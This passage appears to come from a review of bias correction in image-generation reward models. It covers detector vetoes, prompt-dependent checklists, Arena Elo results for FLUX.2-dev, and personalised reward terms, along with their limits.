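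The detectors act as vetoes. If *z* is the standardised preference reward and *v* is 1 when a detector finds a fault that matters for this prompt, the reward becomes

*z* − *v* · max(*z*, 0)

The veto lowers a faulty picture's preference reward from 1.2 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn rewards just by satisfying the detector, which would give it something new to exploit. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detector's verdict as an ordinary reward, the trained generator beat the original in 52.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 63.5% with the veto.

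The detectors did not improve the overall result by themselves. The version without them won 64.2% of comparisons. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators raised this to 66.0%, apparently because the two failed on different prompts. Optimising the preference model alone gave 50.7%, practically no improvement over the original generator, so most of the benefit came from adding the checklists.

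People's votes in blind comparisons on the Arena leaderboard support the result. The final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1,202, up from 1,133 for the original. By the Elo formula, a 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

Ban and colleagues could write a detector for the drift towards photorealism without knowing whether it came from the encoder or the preference labels, but they had to observe the drift first. This method can therefore correct only biases that somebody has already noticed in a trained generator.

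### Does correction only swap one taste for another?

Many of these methods replace a bias with a preference that their developers like better. HP rewards richer pictures. SRPO's developers mainly used it to reward realistic photographs, whereas the Arena project had to add a detector and train against that look because its generator had become too photorealistic. Each correction made sense for its generator and prompts, but neither a more photorealistic look nor a less photorealistic one is neutral.

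Guo and colleagues would presumably see this as another case of developers imposing a general standard on users who want something else. That objection is fair against HP, which ignores the prompt and so can't reward a plain picture when a user asks for one. It applies less to methods that use the prompt to determine when a preference counts. Ba and colleagues give examples where ICT penalises added detail when the prompt includes the word "simple". Ban and colleagues turn the photorealism detector off when the user asks for a photograph.

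Making a reward depend on the prompt measurably improves results. Ban and colleagues' generator won 60.5% of comparisons with the original when they applied the checklist of things that should be absent to every prompt, and 64.2% when they applied it only to strict prompts. The system depends on classifying prompts correctly, which isn't always easy. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand as strict or not, and they agreed with the language model on 89.5% of them.

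Prompts also leave most visual properties unspecified. A prompt for "a dog on a beach" doesn't mention saturation, but a scorer still has to rank a vivid picture against a muted one. The scorer could ignore saturation by default, but that lowers its accuracy if most people prefer the vivid picture.

Personalised scoring would let each user set the default. A simple version adds a personal term to the general score,

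*r*ᵢ(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *u*ᵢ · φ(*x*)

where φ(*x*) is the list of image features and *u*ᵢ is a set of weights fitted to user *i*'s own ratings. Ryu and Yanaka's success in predicting individual tastes suggests that this is feasible. A liking for vivid colour would then count as a bias only for users who don't share it.

The personal term can correct only for preferences that show up in a user's ratings. If somebody has rated 100 landscapes, those ratings provide little information about their taste in faces, so the general score's bias toward attractive faces will carry over unchanged. The personal term also cannot use image features that the encoder fails to capture. Personalised scoring may work least well for people with unusual tastes, who need it most, because such tastes were the hardest to predict in the study by Conwell and colleagues.

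Personalizing a reward model also can't help with every use. A company that filters two billion training images, or a public leaderboard that ranks generators, has no single user whose taste the model could be fitted to, so whoever runs the filter or leaderboard has to choose one set of weights for everybody.
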